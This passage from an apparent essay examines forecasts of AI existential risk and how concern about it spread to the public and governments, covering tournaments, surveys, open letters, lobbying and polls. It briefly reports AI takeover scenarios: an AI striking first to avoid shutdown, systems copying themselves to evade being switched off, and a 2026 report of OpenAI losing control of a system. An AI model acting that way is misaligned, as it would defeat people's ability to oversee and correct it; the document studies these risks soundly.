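By the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear war has a higher expected death toll than AI if catastrophes short of extinction kill more than about 14% of people on average. Someone who accepts those estimates and cares only about people alive today could therefore rank nuclear war first, while a longtermist would rank AI first by a wide margin.

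The organisers also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear war. This fits the neglectedness test, because the first two questions concern additions to current spending and the third starts from nothing. But participants could divide these resources only among catastrophic risks, so their answers don't show whether they would put AI ahead of global health.

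### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months, although both had a financial reason to share their best arguments. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check the answer for decades.

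The format may also be to blame. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Participants complained of slow comment threads, hasty notes and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. One said they often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the question by then.

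Forecasters who expected less danger pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that an AI might strike first to avoid being switched off, or use up resources that people need, and that it would need to succeed only once.

The argument about remote places is a reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but not that it could take over. Ord's figure, unlike the tournament's, includes takeovers that leave most people alive. Part of the gap between Ord's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% therefore exists because they estimate different things.

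Another part of the disagreement comes from doubts about whether very capable AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement must concern what such AI would do.

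### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, chosen because its members disagreed. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks debating 11 people who were worried about AI. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, and the typical worried participant put in 31.

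The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to policymakers' new attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the deadlock. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450.

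The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to be as bad for us as we were for them. The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery in that time.

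Participants also looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

If the case for a high probability were strong enough to convince any careful reader, it should have persuaded more of the sceptics. Their resistance is evidence against explaining the insiders' level of alarm by reasoned comparison. It is weaker evidence about who is right, because the worried participants were just as resistant and the institute had deliberately picked people with firm, opposing views.

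Newcomers change their minds more readily. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the talk, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

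This audience was not typical, since its median estimate was already around 50% on arrival. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Still, the contrast with the tournament is what one would expect if people with little information of their own rely heavily on the first serious case they hear. A movement that introduces thousands of students to AI risk can change many minds with arguments that have little effect on practised forecasters.

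### How the forecasters did on AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
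|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Actual score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These four results give a reader who had trusted both groups equally reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI. On the Olympiad question alone, the odds in the experts' favour are 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds from all four results would overstate the evidence, because a single mistake about AI progress could have produced all of them.

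Forecasters who expected fast progress may still be wrong about the danger. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were more overoptimistic about green technology. Neither group typically beat a simple extension of the current trend. The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and views on long-run risk, from AI or anything else.

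People who worry about AI catastrophe can also be good at forecasting AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a different group, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 results on tests of AI's research ability were mostly accurate.

Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members of a standing panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047, three years before the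 median expert does.

Technical progress therefore seems to have done more than months of debate to bring the two groups together on AI's speed and importance, as we would expect if their views came from reasoned comparison. Their forecasts may still be too cautious. In the same survey, held in April and May, both groups expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. An Anthropic model had already passed three hours before the survey closed.

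### What AI researchers think

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares, who adapted the question for Harvard, report that the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A mean three times the median implies that a minority gave very high figures. The question covers takeover, which the tournament's question did not, and it sets no deadline, so a 5% answer may be less alarming than an answer of 5% by 2100.

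Such surveys probably overrepresent worried researchers, who have more reason to reply. Only 17% of the researchers invited to the previous round, in 2022, took part. However, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts know little about basic AI safety ideas, and that those who know least are the least concerned.

People in AI safety may see this as proof that studying the subject makes people concerned. It could equally mean that people who are already concerned choose to study it, while those who find it silly soon stop reading. The tournament's superforecasters are a better test because they were paid to study the arguments, and most of them remained unconvinced that the probability was high.

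The researchers surveyed in 2023 were also not asked to compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics, so their 5% doesn't show that they rank AI first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) does allow a comparison. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. AI made up about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk in the rapid case but only about 30% in the slow one, so even among AI experts, AI accounts for most of the risk only if progress is rapid. Some respondents added that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

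### Ranking the AI risks themselves

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI with one another. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts completed three rounds in late 2025.

The five risks with the highest expected severity over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. The top four averaged between 3.47 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. AI systems that pursue their own goals were a separate category outside the top five, although "dangerous capabilities" also covers harm from such systems, along with harm from criminals and accidents. Knowing that experts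 are worried about AI is therefore not enough to tell whether they are worried about takeover.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 if governments and companies continued as they were. "Catastrophic" here means, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the results are less alarming than they sound beside the tournament's. The financial threshold is a hundredth of the $10 trillion that FHI once treated as clearly a global catastrophe. An expert who expected nothing worse than a very expensive cyberattack could still have contributed to these estimates.

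### Are the numbers worth anything?

In the essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, Thorstad argues that effective altruists often publish high estimates of existential risk with too little evidence or modelling to support them. *Critical review of The Precipice* makes a similar complaint about Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics.

Published estimates can easily lose their context. Saeri and colleagues write in their introduction that the tournament's forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3%. That figure was the median for the AI experts alone, and it was eight times the superforecasters' median.

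How a question is asked can also change the answer enormously. When the institute gave members of the public examples of low probabilities and asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, their median estimate for human extinction fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. One of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. Such a bias would probably affect all the extinction figures, so it is a bigger problem for the estimated level of AI risk than for its rank.

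Defenders of such estimates reply that a donor who refuses to write down a probability still acts on one, but gives critics nothing to correct. Using words instead does not help, since one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1% and another 20%. Written forecasts also let the institute discover that superforecasters had underestimated AI. These are good reasons to state a number, but they do not make the number evidence, and Ord's 1 in 10 remains one well-informed person's judgement.

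Thorstad has a further objection that applies even if the high estimates are right. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he points out that a species in constant danger has a short future to protect. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to last about 1/*r* centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point then saves, on average,

0.01 × 1/*r* centuries

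If the risk stayed at Ord's total of 1 in 6 a century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would save an expected 0.06 of a century. If the risk were only 1% a century, the same cut would save a whole century, about seventeen times as much.

Ord's answer, from *The Precipice*, is that the period of unusually high risk will be short, and that humanity could be safe for a very long time afterward. If so, getting through this century is very valuable. But the argument requires that the risk is high now and that it will fall sharply later, and the second claim is at least as hard to check as the first. Thorstad's calculation also treats all causes of extinction alike, so it weakens the case for prioritizing AI risk over malaria, but not over engineered viruses.

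### How independent were the outsiders?

About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to the institute's report. In the 2023 follow-up, staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists recommended the worried participants. Agreement with Ord from people with such ties to the movement adds little to what its own surveys already show.

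Superforecasters are a better but imperfect check. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. In an informational cascade, people who knew little about AI would have settled near 5%. The superforecasters' median was less than a tenth of that, so they evidently did not just copy the number. But they may still have picked up the idea that AI ranks highest among the risks from the briefing or the news.

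The superforecasters' ranking is good evidence against a purely local cascade. The experts also did not persuade them of it during the tournament, because few forecasts changed and the superforecasters had already given AI the largest share of the money in the opening survey.

A cascade is a more plausible explanation for the gap in levels. At the start of the 2023 project, the worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics', and evidence available to both sides had not closed the gap. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others would be, a natural mistake for people whose friends and colleagues mostly share their fear. But superforecasters know one another too, and they were better at predicting the tournament's answers mainly because they could predict other superforecasters' answers. Their low figures may therefore partly reflect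 a shared culture of caution.

Both sides in the follow-up said they would change their estimates considerably if their peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they accept that some might just want to agree with their peers. Either way, one person's new estimate could spread among the worried group or among the sceptics faster than the evidence behind it.

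## How AI extinction risk reached the public and governments

The forecasting tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Until then, people who feared an AI takeover had argued mostly with one another and with a few specialists. Within a year, the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a warning about human extinction, and the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety.

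### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

Campos and Schiff trace the change in public and political awareness to the release of ChatGPT. Students, parents and office workers began using a system that could write essays, and newspapers reported its failures and those of its rivals. In one early case, a chatbot tried to persuade a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Readers could take this as a sign of worse to come, as they might a small accident at a nuclear plant.

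OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed within a week, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the head of Stability AI, which builds AI models.

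The letter was about more than extinction. Akhil (2023) explained it to subscribers in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listing biased decisions, disinformation, lost jobs and environmental damage among the harms of AI. As with the institute's 2015 letter, people could sign it without fearing an AI takeover.

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for work on neural networks, left Google and warned of the dangers of AI. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

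According to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risks in public, the question of extinction had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British summit opened at Bletchley Park in November. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. In a declaration published on the opening day, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI might cause "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction.

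### What the statement borrowed from older risks

The signatories of the May statement wanted the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Governments already had treaties, agencies and budgets for both dangers, so a minister who had never heard the argument about superintelligence could tell at once how seriously the signatories wanted governments to take AI.

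The comparison also suggested a remedy, since countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, pointed this out in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and added that the public had paid little attention to pandemics before COVID-19. The release also quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Akhil drew a more pessimistic lesson from the bomb's history. Physicists from the project urged the US government in the summer of 1945 not to use the weapon on Japan, but it dropped two bombs anyway. Akhil asked readers how likely AI labs were to stop under similar pressure.

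The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* lists AI alongside older risks such as nuclear war, not above them. Someone who thought nuclear war was more likely or worse than an AI catastrophe could therefore sign it in good conscience. The headline of the press release went further, placing the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories include Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Their support shows that some people who work on other risks took AI seriously, but not that they ranked it above their own subjects.

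The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics also isn't evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is. People can count warheads and COVID-19 deaths, but those counts don't help estimate the chance of an AI takeover.

The Center for AI Safety also said it wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts feared the most severe risks, because it thought people found such fears difficult to voice. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that the others know it. A long list of eminent names could help to end a reputational cascade, as *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference may have done among researchers. But it could also start an informational cascade among politicians and journalists. The one-sentence statement contained no argument, so readers learned what Hinton and the others had concluded without seeing why.

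### Why 2023 opened a policy window

Famous people had warned about AI for years with little effect on the US government. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in total, and recorded which problems, solutions and events officials discussed in each paragraph. Warnings from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were "hardly present" in the documents, despite heavy press coverage.

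Officials had written far more about AI's benefits, and the problem they raised most often was the risk of failing to realise them. Economic growth and innovation were the dominant theme in 40 of the 63 documents, ethics in 12 and competition with other countries in 4. About 96% of officials' mentions of particular events concerned such things as technical advances, victories at games and military rivalry, and hardly any concerned scandals or protests. Schiff did the coding alone and read mainly documents from the executive branch, so Congress may have been more worried. Still, Open Philanthropy had made AI a major priority by 2016, and four years later government officials had written very little about the danger its staff feared.

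Kingdon's three streams help explain what changed. ChatGPT and GPT-4 provided the problem, or at least made it easy to see, and specialists had policies ready. Along with the pause, the Future of Life Institute proposed new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, outside audits and legal liability for developers. Others proposed requiring companies to get a licence to build the most advanced systems.

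A licensing agency was easier for a government to adopt than a pause. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that, in Kingdon's theory, the strongest proposals are technically viable and easy to carry out. No leading company agreed to a pause, and no government could have imposed one worldwide. A licensing agency would resemble bodies that already oversee drugs and nuclear plants. By autumn, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had included licensing in a plan for AI legislation.

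Politics, the third stream, was unusually open because neither party had settled its view. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, surveyed 129 state legislators and examined bills from 2019 to 2022. It found broad support for AI regulation in both parties, partly because AI had no established committees, lobbies or party positions. Advocates could attach AI to whichever policy area suited them, a tactic the paper calls "subsystem shopping". The paper's cases come from the states, but people worried about catastrophe did something similar in Washington by connecting AI to biological weapons. After hearing testimony making that connection in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul".

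### The dispute over funded advisers

The witnesses Romney heard included Jeff Alstott of RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring to study AI and biosecurity. A month later, Politico described a much larger network in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology experts to work in government for a year or two, was at its centre. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the institute's first group of fellows. More than a dozen fellows were working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

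Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that advises Congress. In April Alstott had sent a detailed licensing proposal to several people outside RAND, saying he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said he made the request because the draft was unfinished.

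Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Tim Stretton, who works at a government watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and its fellows might help write the rules for both. Some of the ties were personal; Karnofsky, for example, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

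Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the institute did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send them to particular offices. Both pointed out that other organisations pay for similar fellowships. Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy.

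The denial about screening was incomplete. In August 2022, an Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider applicants "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and only one focused on space. AI and biotechnology were the donor's two main catastrophic risks, but Congress also lacked expertise in both.

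The fellows' effect is less clear. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and insisted that the senator made his own decisions. The plan did not become law before that Congress ended. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same month as Politico's article, covered fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In its 2024 study of global catastrophes, RAND declined to give any probability for one caused by AI, which doesn't fit the idea that a donor had bought its conclusions.

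The fellowships mattered more for who was available when senators suddenly wanted advice. Supporters and critics agreed that Congress had too few staff who understood AI. Donors who had years earlier ranked AI first had paid to train some, while nobody had spent comparable sums to place advisers who thought the danger was exaggerated. In this way, a founder effect can influence a government even if nobody there joins the founders' movement.

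### Do AI companies gain from talk of extinction?

Many critics suspect that AI companies promote warnings of extinction out of self-interest. A company that says its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Licensing could keep out new competitors, and debates about future superintelligence might delay rules on today's products. Events in 2023 gave the suspicion some support, as company leaders signed the extinction statement and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for licensing.

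Levine argued that rules on the most advanced models would burden rich companies but not start-ups, because start-ups build less dangerous systems. Raji expected licences to entrench the leading companies. Both could be right, since a small company making a medical chatbot might never need a licence, while one trying to catch up with OpenAI would face a new obstacle.

MIRI and Bostrom warned of the danger years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so commercial interest does not explain where the worry came from. It also does not explain why part of the movement opposes the companies' main business. Campos and Schiff describe a growing group of activists who want to halt advanced AI development until developers can guarantee safety. A week after the pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a shutdown in an article for *Time* magazine.

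AI companies did not all behave alike. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reports that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Meta's position does not refute the charge that its rivals' alarm was self-interested, because self-interest could explain Meta's scepticism just as easily. The company gave its models away for others to use and adapt, so it had more to lose from licensing than its rivals did.

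Company leaders can sincerely believe that AI threatens human survival and still benefit commercially from saying so. Commercial interest may have helped amplify the warning in 2023, when endorsements from chief executives made it front-page news. It cannot explain why effective altruists ranked AI risk so highly, because they already did so when the companies were small or did not exist.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

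In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present risks. They assumed, as Raji did, that fear of a future catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this assumption with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

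In three experiments during 2024, three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions, while a control group read nothing. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third answered all three questions.

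The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This difference did not appear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

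These results count against a simple version of the distraction argument. But participants could give every danger a high rating, while legislators with limited time have to choose which ones to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites other researchers who think influential governance agendas have made present harms less visible.

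Some early evidence suggests that work on AI's present harms still attracted substantial funding as talk of extinction spread. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects on society. Nobody knows what these foundations would have given without the talk of extinction.

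Extinction warnings have been less successful at getting the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the statement and the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

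An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

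The method measures only relative appeal, so an extinction message could move many people and still rank last. The researchers also work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, and they were looking for the most useful slogan. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they cannot relate to their own lives, but the message test did not examine any of these explanations.

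Still, the searches fit the availability heuristic. The death of a teenager whose name and photograph were public prompted people to look up regulation, which a warning from eminent scientists had not done. If an availability cascade about AI is under way among the general public, it seems to concern chatbots' effects on children more than AI takeover.

### What the public thinks

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same survey question for six years (*Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026).

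| Year | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and the public warnings were both spreading. The later figures make it easier to tell whether people were responding to better technology or to social amplification. AI systems improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, but the share of worried Americans did not change. Public concern seems to have responded to AI's arrival in ordinary life and the news, and much less to each further advance. However, the survey question offered only three answers, so some people who were already worried may have become far more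 worried without changing their answer.

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, 63% told Pew so, while 2% said it was advancing too slowly. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 put the share who said "too quickly" at 64%, and YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in all of them. It also cited a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

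People can believe that AI might threaten humanity and still worry more about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. The survey asked about importance, not the chance of extinction, so its results can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' estimates. But it suggests that after more than two years of prominent warnings, the public had added AI to its worries without putting it at the top or adopting the effective altruists' ranking.

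### The fall and return of official attention

Governments changed course faster than public opinion did. Jacobson and colleagues cite two signs of the US government's shift in 2025. It renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its officials took a different line at that year's international summit in Paris, which France called an "Action" summit. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as favouring faster development over reducing risk. They also report that new political committees aimed to elect opponents of AI regulation.

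The decline in 2025 followed a change of administration, and in Kingdon's account a new government can close a policy window as well as open one. Technical progress cannot explain the decline, because AI did not become less capable. Public worry barely changed, so Downs's cycle fits the episode less well than Kingdon's account.

The subject returned in 2026. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected more politics than policy that year, because voters cared more about AI but neither party had a popular proposal to offer them. The Future of Life Institute's newsletters that summer reported that President Trump had issued a new executive order, the Illinois legislature had passed a strong safety law, and OpenAI had lost control of an AI system. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow AI development.

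These events suggest that progress in AI, not just publicity, contributed to the 2026 revival. In 2023 politicians were reacting mainly to experts' predictions about future systems, while the OpenAI incident involved an existing system. But 2026 was also a midterm election year, which gave politicians a strong reason to take up an issue on which two-thirds of voters agreed.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Reason* magazine (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The licensing plans of 2023 would have let the leading companies keep building more powerful models with the government's approval, but this bill would make them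 stop, so it is difficult to see how talk of extinction serves their interests here.
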